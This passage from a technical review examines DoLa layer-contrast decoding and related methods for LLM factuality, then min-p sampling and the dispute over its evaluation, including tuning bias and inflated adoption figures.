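Before decoding starts, the user picks a range of candidate layers. For LLaMA-7B, this is either the lower half (0 to 15) or the upper half (16 to 31), and only even-numbered layers count. DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", then repeats these steps for every token:

1. Read off a prediction from each candidate layer.
2. Choose the layer whose prediction differs most from that of the last layer.
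3. Discard every token whose final probability is below a tenth of the top token's, as in two-model contrastive decoding.
4. For the remaining tokens, subtract the early log-probability from the final one, and rescale.

The method measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average, $R = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log_2\frac{P(v)}{R(v)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\log_2\frac{Q(v)}{R(v)}$$

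This is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no token in common. Here is a made-up example with two candidate layers:

| | "Seattle" | "Olympia" | "Tacoma" | Divergence from last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | |
| Layer 24 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.017 bits |
| Layer 16 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.139 bits |
| Last layer divided by layer 16 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | |
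| After rescaling | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.05 | |

DoLa selects layer 16, and all three tokens pass the cutoff of 0.05. Subtracting log-probabilities is the same as dividing probabilities, and this division moves "Olympia" above "Seattle" in the ranking.

Chuang and colleagues also lower the scores of tokens already in the text, because DoLa tends to cause repetition in long chains of thought. The whole procedure slows generation by 1 to 8%.

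### The original results

The table shows scores for the first LLaMA models with and without DoLa. FACTOR gives the model a long passage and four continuations, one of which is factually correct.

| | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 26.9% → 40.8% | 32.4% → 44.6% | 31.7% → 49.1% | 34.8% → 49.2% |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 25.6% → 32.2% | 28.3% → 28.9% | 31.7% → 30.5% | 30.8% → 31.1% |
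| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 40.6% → 63.8% | 43.3% → 64.9% | 49.5% → 62.3% | 46.9% → 64.6% |
| FACTOR, news | 58.3% → 62.0% | 61.1% → 62.5% | 63.8% → 65.4% | 63.6% → 66.2% |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 58.6% → 62.2% | 62.6% → 66.2% | 69.5% → 70.3% | 72.2% → 72.4% |
| StrategyQA | 60.1% → 64.1% | 66.6% → 67.6% | 69.9% → 72.1% | 70.5% → 72.9% |
| GSM8K | 10.8% → 10.5% | 16.7% → 18.0% | 33.8% → 35.5% | 51.2% → 54.0% |

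DoLa raises scores on FACTOR and the reasoning tests by at most 4 points. On GSM8K, it raises LLaMA-65B's score by 2.8 points, about half the gain O'Brien and Lewis got by subtracting a small model.

The gains in written TruthfulQA answers look much larger, at 12 to 17 points. These scores count answers that are both truthful and informative. The prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" when unsure, which counts as truthful but uninformative. LLaMA-33B gave that reply 38% of the time with greedy decoding and 8% with DoLa, and its share of truthful answers actually fell, from 62.5% to 56.4%. Among its informative answers, the truthful share rose from 46% to 53%, a gain of 7 points instead of 17. On the other three models, the same calculation still gives gains of 11 to 14 points, so fewer refusals explain only part of the result. (The repetition penalty may have caused some of the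 drop in refusals, if it also applied to words in the prompt, because those include "I have no comment".)

The multiple-choice results depend heavily on the metric. MC1 measures whether the model ranks the best true answer above all the false ones. MC2 is the share of the total score assigned to true answers, so it also depends on how far apart the scores are. DoLa raises MC2 by 13 to 23 points, but it raises MC1 by more than a point only on the smallest model.

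Some of the MC2 gain may come from how Chuang and colleagues computed the scores. They gave tokens below the cutoff a score of −1000, so one such token outweighs everything else in an answer. An answer's score could then depend mostly on how many of its tokens fall below the cutoff, and the early layer doesn't affect that number. They also left out the final rescaling for this test, and with it LLaMA-7B's MC2 was 52.2% instead of 63.8%.

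### A different range of layers for each task

Chuang and colleagues chose the range of layers by validation. For TruthfulQA and FACTOR, they split the benchmark in two and used each half to choose the range for the other. For the reasoning tasks, they used GSM8K training problems. The highest range worked best on TruthfulQA and the lowest on everything else, for all four models. They suggest that TruthfulQA's short answers consist mostly of key facts, while longer texts contain many ordinary words that don't need a late layer. To choose a range, a user therefore has to know the kind of task or have examples with known answers.

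DoLa's control experiments also fit poorly with the idea that facts emerge in later layers. When layer 0 was always the one subtracted, LLaMA-7B's MC1 on TruthfulQA was 31.6%, compared with 32.2% for full DoLa and 25.6% without it. The hidden state at layer 0 reflects only the most recent token and nothing about the question, so its prediction can at best reflect which words tend to follow that token. Nearly all of the gain was therefore possible without an early layer that favors a plausible wrong answer.

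Choosing a layer at random at each step lowered FACTOR scores on three models but raised them on LLaMA-7B. A fixed layer, chosen by validation, did slightly better than the one DoLa picks at each step in most comparisons on TruthfulQA and FACTOR. On GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, DoLa cut accuracy on FACTOR's news questions from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues suggest that such a small model has learned too few facts for its layers to differ usefully.

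### Why subtracting a flat prediction changes nothing

Suppose that the early layer gives every token in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens the same probability, $1/V$. The score of a token $v$ is then

$$\log p_{\text{last}}(v) - \log \frac{1}{V} = \log p_{\text{last}}(v) + \log V$$

Every token gets the same bonus, $\log V$, which cancels out in the rescaling. What remains is the model's ordinary distribution with the unlikely tokens cut off, and greedy decoding picks the same token as before. (Without the rescaling, each extra token adds $\log V$ to an answer's total score. This favors long answers and could be another reason for the high MC2 scores.)

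Subtracting a nearly flat prediction changes very little. If all its probabilities lie within 10% of $1/V$, the subtraction can change the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by a factor of at most 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22. It can then change the greedy choice only where the second most probable token is at least 82% as probable as the first.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, measured how flat DoLa's early predictions are in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,000 trivia questions. The early predictions had an average entropy of 11.75 nats, close to the maximum of 11.76 for the model's 128,256 tokens, compared with 1.37 for the full model. The early prediction is about as uncertain as an even choice among 127,000 tokens, and the final one is about as uncertain as an even choice among four. On average, the early layer's 25 most probable tokens included fewer than one of the full model's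 top 25.

Average entropy can't rule out a useful signal, since a few tokens could have several times the typical probability without changing the average much. But in the one plotted example, even the early layer's largest logits were below 0.3. The benchmark results also suggest that the subtraction does little on this model. DoLa raised the model's score on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, from 67.0% to 67.3%, and its MC1 score on TruthfulQA from 38.6% to 38.7%.

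If early layers give flat predictions, the earliest layer allowed will usually differ most from the last one. Yu and colleagues found this pattern on TruthfulQA, where DoLa always chose layer 16 when it could use the upper half of the layers and layer 0 when it could use the lower half. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) reports a similar tendency in LLaMA-7B. The choice of layer therefore depends less on the individual token than DoLa's design suggests.

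### A test on confident errors

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether subtracting a layer can correct mistakes that a model makes with high confidence. They took 200 wrong and 200 correct answers to factual questions, all with an average probability per token of at least 0.95. They tried 24 settings on instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, varying the layer, the strength of the subtraction and whether they normalized the logits. A setting was acceptable only if the model kept at least 97% of its correct answers.

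The best acceptable settings produced a net gain of 2 to 4 correct answers. Settings with stronger effects also lost more correct answers. Subtracting a middle layer at a strength of 0.5 corrected 11% of Mistral's errors but made 8% of its correct answers wrong. On Qwen, subtracting the normalized logits of the third-to-last layer at the same strength preserved only 55.5% of the correct answers. Subtracting the raw logits of the second-to-last layer preserved 1%, even at a strength of 0.2, and moved the typical correct token from 7th place to about 4,500th.

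This simplified version of DoLa subtracts a fraction of the logits from a fixed earlier layer. Standard DoLa would have even less room to correct such errors, because its cutoff excludes every other token when one has a probability above 10/11.

A wider comparison on four models included a greedy control, which matters because rerunning greedy decoding also removed some of the errors:

| | Errors removed, greedy | Errors removed, DoLa | Correct answers kept, DoLa |
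|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3.7% | 6.2% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.7% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 3.4% | 99.0% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.5% | 2.2% | 98.3% |

Huang and colleagues argue that the failure occurs because middle layers don't contain the rare facts in question. Suppose a wrong token leads the right one by a margin $M$ in the final logits, and the middle layer's logits for the two tokens differ by at most $d$. After subtracting the middle layer at strength $\alpha$, the wrong token still leads by at least $M - \alpha d$. They put $M$ at 3.8 or more and $\alpha d$ at 0.3 to 0.6, so the wrong token still scores higher than the right one.

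The arithmetic is sound, but the argument assumes that the model never learned the fact. The measurements only partly support that assumption. When a confident answer was wrong, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked 5th or 6th on TriviaQA. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, it ranked 16th for Qwen and 42nd for Mistral. A low rank could mean either that the model never learned the fact or that later layers suppressed it.

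### Choosing a better contrast

If the early prediction is too flat to be useful, subtracting a sharper one may help. PruneCD runs the model a second time without a few of its middle layers (6, 7, 9 and 12 in one example) and subtracts the resulting prediction. Because the remaining layers still run to the end, this prediction is much sharper than the early one, with an average entropy of 2.27, and shares an average of 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model. PruneCD chooses which layers to skip by removing them one at a time and picking those whose removal most reduces accuracy on TruthfulQA validation questions.

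These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| | Greedy | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 67.0% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Natural Questions | 37.0% | 37.3% | 37.6% |
| StrategyQA | 75.4% | 73.4% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K | 77.2% | 78.2% | 81.4% |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 38.6% | 38.7% | 42.8% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 37.3% | 52.6% | 79.0% |

The last row is misleading because PruneCD often made the model write "I have no comment" and then explain why it was unsure, which the automatic judges scored as both truthful and informative. The gains are only about half a point on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which test factual recall directly. The 4.2-point gain on GSM8K is more convincing, and it remained when the experimenters used one setting for all tasks. This resembles the results of O'Brien and Lewis, whose two-model contrast improved mathematical reasoning but not factual recall.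 PruneCD may therefore be better suited to mathematical reasoning than to improving factual accuracy, its intended purpose.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LayerCake*, weaken the model through its attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from earlier ones. One weakened copy mostly ignores punctuation in layers 0 to 4. Another ignores words that carry meaning in layers 5 to 16. With both kinds of damage, a model that had named baseball as Japan's most popular sport switched to sumo. The method contrasts the normal prediction with each copy and averages the two results. These are the scores for Llama-2-7B:

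| | Greedy | DoLa | LayerCake |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 34.2% | 33.4% | 37.7% |
| StrategyQA | 61.0% | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| FACTOR, expert questions | 63.6% | 47.0% | 67.4% |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 41.1% | 41.1% | 51.1% |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 18.2% | 18.1% | 21.6% |

The 10-point gain in exact match on TriviaQA would be the largest gain in factual recall from any of these methods, but some of it may come from longer responses. Greedy decoding scores lower on F1 (40.1%) than on exact match, which is impossible under the usual definitions, so "exact match" here probably counts any response that contains the answer. On F1, which penalizes extra words, the gain is only 5.4 points.

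FACTOR's expert set has only 236 questions, so LayerCake's lead over greedy decoding there is nine questions. DoLa lost 17 points on this set, whereas Chuang and colleagues found that it gained on the other FACTOR questions. An unsuitable range of layers might explain the loss. LayerCake's performance also depends heavily on its layer ranges. Ignoring meaningful words in layers 17 to 27 instead of 5 to 16 lowered MC1 to 29.5%, worse than greedy decoding.

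Sakai and colleagues keep DoLa's subtraction and change only how the layer is chosen. They test three rules, which pick the layer whose attention pattern differs most from the last layer's, the layer with the most evenly spread attention, or the layer with the most concentrated attention. On LLaMA-7B, the concentrated-attention rule raised MC2 from DoLa's 56.5% to 62.8% but lowered MC1 from 34.6% to 33.4%. On FACTOR, the attention rules scored about the same as DoLa.

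The two opposite rules had nearly the same effect on most models. On LLaMA-13B, the rule based on spread-out attention gave an MC2 of 60.4% and the rule based on concentrated attention gave 60.7%. On Mistral-7B, both gave 56.3%. If attention showed where facts enter the network, opposite rules should not work equally well. The paper's reruns also give DoLa some independent support, since DoLa raised MC1 by 1.6 to 9.3 points on the four LLaMA models.

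### Evidence that a model stores something it doesn't express

A layer may contain a fact even if its early prediction is flat. Training only requires the last layer to work with the output map, so a middle layer may contain the information in a form that the map can't decode. A common alternative is a probe, a simple classifier trained to extract the information from the hidden state.

Huang and colleagues trained probes to tell confident correct answers from confident errors. In the middle and later layers of Mistral-7B, the probes ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 75 to 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The hidden states therefore contain information about whether an answer is likely to be wrong, but this doesn't show that they contain the right answer. The probes might have learned only that answers about obscure subjects are often wrong.

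Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested a case in which the probe has to find the answer itself. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John, even though Mary's name is closer to "leave". They wrote 48 such items in English, Chinese and German, half like the "told" sentence and half like the "promised" one, and compared each model's answers with what a probe could read from its layers.

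On sentences of the "promised" kind, Qwen3-0.6B chose the right person 25% of the time, while the best probe scored 90%. The much larger Qwen3-14B got 58% right when choosing between paraphrases, and its best probe scored 100%. These probe scores are optimistic because they come from only 24 sentences and the best-scoring layer.

A probe can also succeed by detecting the verb, since "promised" always points to the first name. Lu and colleagues therefore tested each probe on verbs left out of its training data. Only the 14B model's probe passed this test for these sentences, so the larger gap on the small model is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

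They then changed the hidden states to test whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Shifting the states along the probe's direction had no effect on the answers. Copying in a hidden state from another run raised accuracy by 37 points, but in instruction-tuned models this worked best about ten layers after the probe's best layer. Information can thus be readable in one layer but affect the output only through another, so a good probe score doesn't show that a layer is worth subtracting.

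A more convincing demonstration would bring out correct answers that the intervention could not have supplied. *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (Sun, Yong and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this for instruction following. It tests DoLa on FLAN-T5, a family of models that read the whole input with one network and write the output with another. DoLa helped the smallest model follow instructions but made two of the three larger ones worse at it, and the predictions from the middle layers were unstable.

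They then computed a single direction from 100 examples and added it to a middle layer's hidden state. On a test where the model must give a familiar proverb an unusual ending, FLAN-T5-Large's accuracy on 300 new examples rose from 52.0% to 99.7%. They report results for the best layer and strength, which slightly overstates the improvement. But one fixed direction can't contain hundreds of different endings, so the model must have taken each ending from its instruction, which it could already process but needed help acting on.

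For facts, the nearest equivalent is inference-time intervention, which shifts hidden states using a classifier trained on TruthfulQA. For LLaMA-7B's written answers, Chuang and colleagues list a score of 43.5% with this method, compared with 40.8% for DoLa and 26.9% for greedy decoding. Because the classifier was trained on the same benchmark used for these scores, the intervention may have steered the model away from popular myths in general, without bringing out the particular facts needed to answer the questions.

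## Min-p: cutting off unlikely tokens

Most contrastive methods discard tokens that are far less probable than the top one before subtracting. Min-p sampling uses only that cutoff. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Turning Up the Heat* for sampling at high temperatures, where text becomes more varied but usually incoherent. Reviewers at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, rated the paper among the best submissions. A second group then reanalyzed the evidence and rejected most of the paper's conclusions. Much of the dispute is about how many settings the experimenters tried for each method, which matters in any comparison of decoding algorithms.

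### How the cutoff works

Min-p repeats three steps for every token:

1. Find the probability of the most probable token, $p_{\max}$.
2. Discard every token whose probability is below $b \times p_{\max}$. The user chooses the fraction $b$, usually 0.05 or 0.1.
3. Rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and draw a token.

A token $v$ therefore survives if

$$p(v) \ge b \, p_{\max}$$

Min-p uses the same inequality as the plausibility constraint in contrastive decoding, so O'Brien and Lewis were in effect testing min-p when they turned off the subtraction as a control. Setting the fraction $b$ to 0 gives plain sampling, and raising it to 1 gives greedy decoding.

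Min-p and top-p differ most when the model is very confident or very unsure. Suppose the five most probable tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three, because their probabilities add up to 90%. Min-p at 0.1 sets its threshold at 8% and keeps only the first. Now suppose 100 tokens each have a probability of 1%. Top-p drops ten of them, although they are as likely as the rest, and min-p keeps all 100.

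One of the paper's examples is a sentence that describes a rainbow as resulting from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. These are the probabilities of the next word. Both cutoffs apply after the temperature of 3, with settings that appear to be 0.9 for top-p and 0.1 for min-p:

| | "light" | "sunlight" | "water" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cutoff | 98.3% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
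| Temperature 3, no cutoff | 34.4% | 8.1% | 3.4% | 54.1% |
| Temperature 3, top-p | 38.2% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 49.0% |
| Temperature 3, min-p | 80.9% | 19.1% | 0 | 0 |

At a temperature of 3, more than half of the probability goes to tokens that originally had almost none. Top-p has to keep most of these tokens to reach 90% of the total probability, while min-p removes them all.

Nguyen and colleagues pair this with a sentence from a fight scene that could continue in many ways. By their numbers, min-p reduces variety there, although they say it increases it. The share of probability that survives the cutoff is the top word's probability before the cutoff divided by its probability afterwards, which is 64% for min-p and 91% for top-p. A cutoff can only remove options, so min-p can add variety only by making a higher temperature usable.

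### Temperature before or after the cutoff

The same two settings can produce very different text depending on which one the software applies first. Since probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, a token passes the cutoff if its logit is close enough to the highest one:

$$z_{\max} - z_v \le \ln\frac{1}{b}$$

For a fraction of 0.1, the largest allowed gap is 2.3. Applying the temperature first divides every logit by $T$, and with it the gap. The condition becomes

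$$\frac{z_{\max} - z_v}{T} \le \ln\frac{1}{b}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad z_{\max} - z_v \le \ln\frac{1}{b^T}$$

Flattening the distribution and then cutting at $b$ is therefore the same as cutting the original distribution at $b^T$ and then flattening what remains. These are the equivalent fractions:

| Fraction | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.224 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.000125 |
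| 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.343 |

A cutoff of 0.1 at a temperature of 3 is thus equivalent to a cutoff of 0.001 in the original distribution. In the rainbow example, "water" is originally about a thousandth as probable as "light", so it is narrowly excluded.

Nguyen and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. They report that the Hugging Face library, which they used for their first study with human raters, applied the temperature after the cutoff. vLLM, another popular program for running models, applies it before. With a fraction of 0.05 and a temperature of 3, a token must be at least 5% as probable as the top token to pass the cutoff in Hugging Face, but only 0.0125% as probable in vLLM, a threshold 400 times lower.

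### Accuracy at different temperatures

The original paper's main benchmark results are for the base model Mistral-7B, with worked examples in the prompt. Its main comparison used fractions of 0.05 and 0.1 for min-p but only 0.9 for top-p. The GPQA results use the full question set, not just the Diamond subset.

| Temperature | GSM8K, no cutoff | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, no cutoff | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
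|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6% | 36.1% | 35.2% | 27.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 27.7% | 30.9% | 22.8% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 18.4% | 25.2% | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 24.6% |

Min-p clearly does better than top-p at a temperature of 1.5 or 2, at least with these settings. But GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would give 25%, and Mistral-7B hardly does better than that at any temperature. Min-p's 24.6% at a temperature of 3 shows only that the model still gives readable answers.

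Larger models show a similar pattern. On GSM8K at a temperature of 3, Llama-3.1-70B scored 61.0% with a min-p fraction of 0.2 and 0.1% with top-p. At a temperature of 0.7, it scored 92.4% with min-p and 93.5% with top-p.

Mistral-7B scored 39.4% on GSM8K with greedy decoding, higher than with any setting in the table. Min-p therefore mostly limits the damage from a high temperature, and the model could solve these problems without it.

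Nguyen and colleagues do list some cases in which min-p beats greedy decoding. On GSM8K, the best min-p setting added 1.0 point for Mistral-7B (13 of 1,319 problems) and 0.15 points for Llama-3.1-8B (2 problems). The gains on GPQA look larger. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, scored 32.4% with min-p and 27.2% with greedy decoding. But this set has only 448 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the 32.4% is the best of 18 min-p settings. Top-p also beat greedy decoding when the experimenters tried several settings. On Llama-3.1-8B, its best GPQA score was 31.9%, compared with 32.1% for min-p and 29.0% for greedy decoding.

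More surprisingly, a supplementary table shows Mistral-7B scoring 44.1% on GSM8K with a fraction of 0.7 and a temperature of 0.7, almost 5 points above the greedy score reported elsewhere in the paper. All 15 settings in the table with a temperature of 1 or below beat that greedy score. But the equivalent fraction at this setting is 0.78, so the method can differ from greedy decoding only where two tokens are almost equally probable, which makes a 5-point gain hard to account for. The table has no greedy score of its own, and the paper's list of best results omits the 44.1%, so a different prompt or scoring rule may explain the gap.

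(At least one other row is probably wrong. For min-p at 0.1 and temperatures of 1.5, 2 and 3, the paper gives exactly the same GSM8K scores for Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B: 75.44%, 52.08% and 2.50%.)

The supplementary results also include stronger baselines than the main table. On Mistral-7B at a temperature of 2, combining top-p at 0.5 with top-k at 10 scored 30.4% on GSM8K, five times min-p's score in the main table. A stricter cutoff also helped min-p. At a temperature of 3, raising its fraction from 0.3 to 0.7 increased its score from 13.3% to 40.4%. In these tests, the strictness of the cutoff mattered at least as much as the rule that set it, and the strictest cutoffs worked best because they made sampling almost greedy.

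### How extra tuning creates a winner

Trying more settings raises the best score even if none of the settings is really better. Suppose that two samplers both have a true accuracy of 40% at every setting, and that chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, this is the average best score:

| Settings tried | Best score |
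|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% |
| 2 | 40.6% |
| 10 | 41.5% |
| 20 | 41.9% |
| 100 | 42.5% |

A researcher who tries ten settings for a new method and one for the baseline will therefore report a gain of 1.5 points on average, even though the methods are equally good. The new method will also come first 91% of the time, because each of the 11 settings is equally likely to have the top score and 10 of them belong to the new method. With twice as many settings as the baseline, it will come first two-thirds of the time.

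In practice, similar settings tend to get similar scores, so ten of them leave less room for luck than ten independent tries. But settings also differ in quality, and the method tested with more of them is more likely to include a good one, which gives it an advantage beyond luck.

This problem prompted the reanalysis. In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) recalls that a labmate spent three months trying to improve on min-p and found that almost any sampler could look best if the others were tuned less.

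### The sweep with equal tuning

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, compared min-p with other sampling methods on GSM8K, giving each method the same amount of tuning. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of nine models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, with up to 9 billion weights. For each model, they tried 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six cutoff values each for min-p, top-p and top-k at every temperature. They repeated each setting with three random seeds. The experiments, including a later rerun, took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia A100 graphics processors.

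They then drew between 1 and 100 settings at random, the same number for each sampler, and recorded each sampler's best score. They repeated the draw 150 times and averaged the results. (Plain sampling has only the temperature to vary, so they couldn't tune it as much.) In a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), Schaeffer writes that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and that top-p did better on the other three.

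The original authors objected to the prompt, which Schaeffer and colleagues had formatted for Llama models in every test, using a command copied from the original authors' public notebook. Schaeffer and colleagues reran the sweep with the standard format and got nearly the same results, except that min-p scored higher on 2 of 12 models, the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Min-p may therefore help some models, though two successes in 12 are weak support for a general advantage.

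Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a second analysis, which was unfair to min-p. They drew the same number of settings for each sampler, then subtracted the best score among the three other samplers from min-p's best score. The other samplers together therefore had three times as many chances to produce the top score. If all four samplers were equally good, min-p would come first only a quarter of the time. The first analysis is better evidence because it avoids this problem by giving each sampler its own curve.

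The sweep measures the best score at any temperature, and many of the models did best at low temperatures, where a cutoff has little to remove. It therefore shows only that min-p rarely raises a model's best accuracy on GSM8K. It doesn't contradict the finding that, at a temperature of 2, min-p at 0.1 loses less accuracy than top-p at 0.9. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, but point out that results there are worse overall.

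### Stories rated by people

Accuracy may be the wrong test for a method meant to make writing more varied. In the original study with human raters, 54 people read short stories by Llama 3 70B and scored their quality and diversity from 1 to 10. For each method and setting, they saw three stories. These are the average scores, with quality first and diversity second:

| Temperature | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.05 | Top-p 0.1 | Min-p 0.2 |
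|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.67, 7.04 | 8.02, 7.74 | 5.96, 2.40 | 7.06, 5.83 |
| 2 | 7.75, 7.66 | 7.98, 7.96 | 5.43, 1.83 | 7.62, 6.91 |
| 3 | 7.11, 7.49 | 7.57, 7.66 | 5.75, 2.25 | 7.74, 7.60 |

The original paper concluded that min-p scored consistently higher "across all settings", based on one statistical test on the combined data. But top-p at 0.1 is a poor baseline for variety. It keeps only one token whenever the top token has a probability of at least 10%, so it is close to greedy decoding and tends to produce the same story three times. Including the top-p 0.1 scores in the average makes min-p's advantage look much larger than it is against top-p at 0.9.

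Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a third of the scores in the public data were for plain sampling, which the reviewed paper didn't mention. They compared min-p at 0.05 with plain sampling and with top-p at 0.9, separately for quality and diversity at each of the three temperatures, for a total of 12 comparisons. Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the usual 5% level and in two at the 1% level.

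With 12 tests, however, one or two false positives would not be surprising. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.4%. Only the quality comparison with plain sampling at a temperature of 3 met this stricter threshold. In the raters' written comments, Schaeffer and colleagues counted more people who preferred plain sampling than min-p, and only slightly more who preferred min-p than top-p.

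A non-significant result doesn't show that two methods are equal. Min-p's average was higher in all 12 comparisons, though most of the differences were too small to be conclusive. Neither group's tests account for the fact that every rater saw the same three stories for each setting. Adding raters therefore gives a better estimate of how good those stories were, but not of how good the sampler is. One unusually good story could account for a difference of 0.3 points.

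After the two groups met, the original authors added the missing scores to their table, but Schaeffer and colleagues complain that the conclusions stayed the same. The original authors also ran a new study using vLLM, which applies the temperature before the cutoff. They set top-p to 0.9 and 0.95, had people read one complete story per setting, and told them to penalize incoherent text. In the first study, people had given 7 or 8 out of 10 to a broken passage with phrases like "water cascader down massive cavern".

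These are the new scores, again with quality first. The column for no cutoff is the average of two sets of ratings:

| Temperature | No cutoff | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3, 6.6 | 6.7, 6.2 | 7.6, 7.0 | 7.2, 6.5 | 7.3, 6.6 |
| 2 | 1.2, 1.2 | 7.4, 7.0 | 7.5, 7.1 | 1.4, 1.4 | 6.0, 5.8 |
| 3 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.2, 1.3 | 5.8, 5.9 | 1.0, 1.1 | 1.3, 1.3 |

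Applying the temperature first greatly reduced the quality of the stories. Min-p at 0.05 and a temperature of 3 scored 7.57 in the first study and 1.3 in the new one, which fits the 400-fold difference in the threshold. Other things changed too, including the raters and their instructions, but these are unlikely to explain a drop of 6 points. The new study also gives the best evidence for min-p, since at a temperature of 3 only min-p at 0.1 still produced readable stories.

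But a writer can choose a lower temperature. Min-p's best scores, 7.6 for quality and 7.1 for diversity, are only slightly above the 7.4 and 7.0 for top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 2, and the differences are within the margin of error. The paper lists the diversity score for min-p at 0.05 and a temperature of 2 as 7.80, which would be the highest in the study. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the published data give 5.80, the value in the table above. People also read only one story per setting, so it is unclear what "diversity" means here.

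### Stories rated by another model

Nguyen and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge creative writing by OpenChat 3.5, a small open model. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo compared a text from the tested sampler with one from plain sampling at a temperature of 1, so a win rate of 50% means that neither method was better. At a temperature of 1, min-p at 0.05 won 52.0% of the time, compared with 50.1% for top-p at 0.9. At a temperature of 1.5, min-p at 0.1 won 56.5% of the time.

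Schaeffer and colleagues found that these tests tried more than twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and more than ten times as many as for plain sampling. They also point out that, at a temperature of 1, the paper's main table reported 52.0% for min-p, where another setting scored 50.1%, and 50.1% for top-p, where another setting scored 50.4%. This choice makes little difference, because each score has a margin of error of 3.7 points and all four are compatible with 50%.

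The complete list of scores, now in the paper's appendix, includes one rerun of the best setting with a different random seed. The win rate fell from 56.5% to 52.9%, which is no longer significantly above 50%. Such a drop would be expected if the original score was the highest of many partly because of luck.

Top-p did perform very poorly in these tests at a temperature of 1.5, with win rates of 0 to 2% at top-p values from 0.9 to 0.98 and 24% at 0.8. But an early version of the paper lists a win rate of 53.2% for plain sampling at the same temperature. That is hard to believe, because plain sampling has no cutoff and should produce even worse text than top-p at 0.98.

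In a later test, GPT-4o scored stories that Mistral-7B and a 1-billion-weight Llama model wrote from three prompts. Averaged over temperatures from 0.5 to 5, min-p beat top-p by 0.4 to 0.7 points out of 10 on creativity, originality, narrative flow, emotional impact and imagery. But higher temperatures didn't raise the creativity scores. Mistral-7B's score with min-p fell from 5.56 at a temperature of 0.5 to 3.44 at 2 and 1.78 at 3. At 0.5, its score with top-p was also 5.56.

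### The adoption figures

The reviewed paper said that more than 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p and that they had a total of 1.1 million stars, which are a rough measure of a project's popularity. Three of the four reviewers and the area chair, who oversees the reviews, praised this adoption. When Schaeffer and colleagues added up the stars of the leading language-model projects, they got only 453,000. The original authors explained that they had searched GitHub for "min-p", which also finds many unrelated files, and they withdrew both numbers.

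The replacement statement lists widely used programs that offer min-p as an option, including Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this measures how popular the programs are, not how many people turn min-p on. Nguyen and colleagues reply that usage data are hard to get because providers generally don't collect or publish them. Some people do find min-p practical. For example, Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and training models, recommends a min-p fraction of 0.05 for a heavily compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, to avoid very rare tokens. But popularity is no evidence that min-p beats a well-tuned top-p.

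### Later samplers and the same baseline problem

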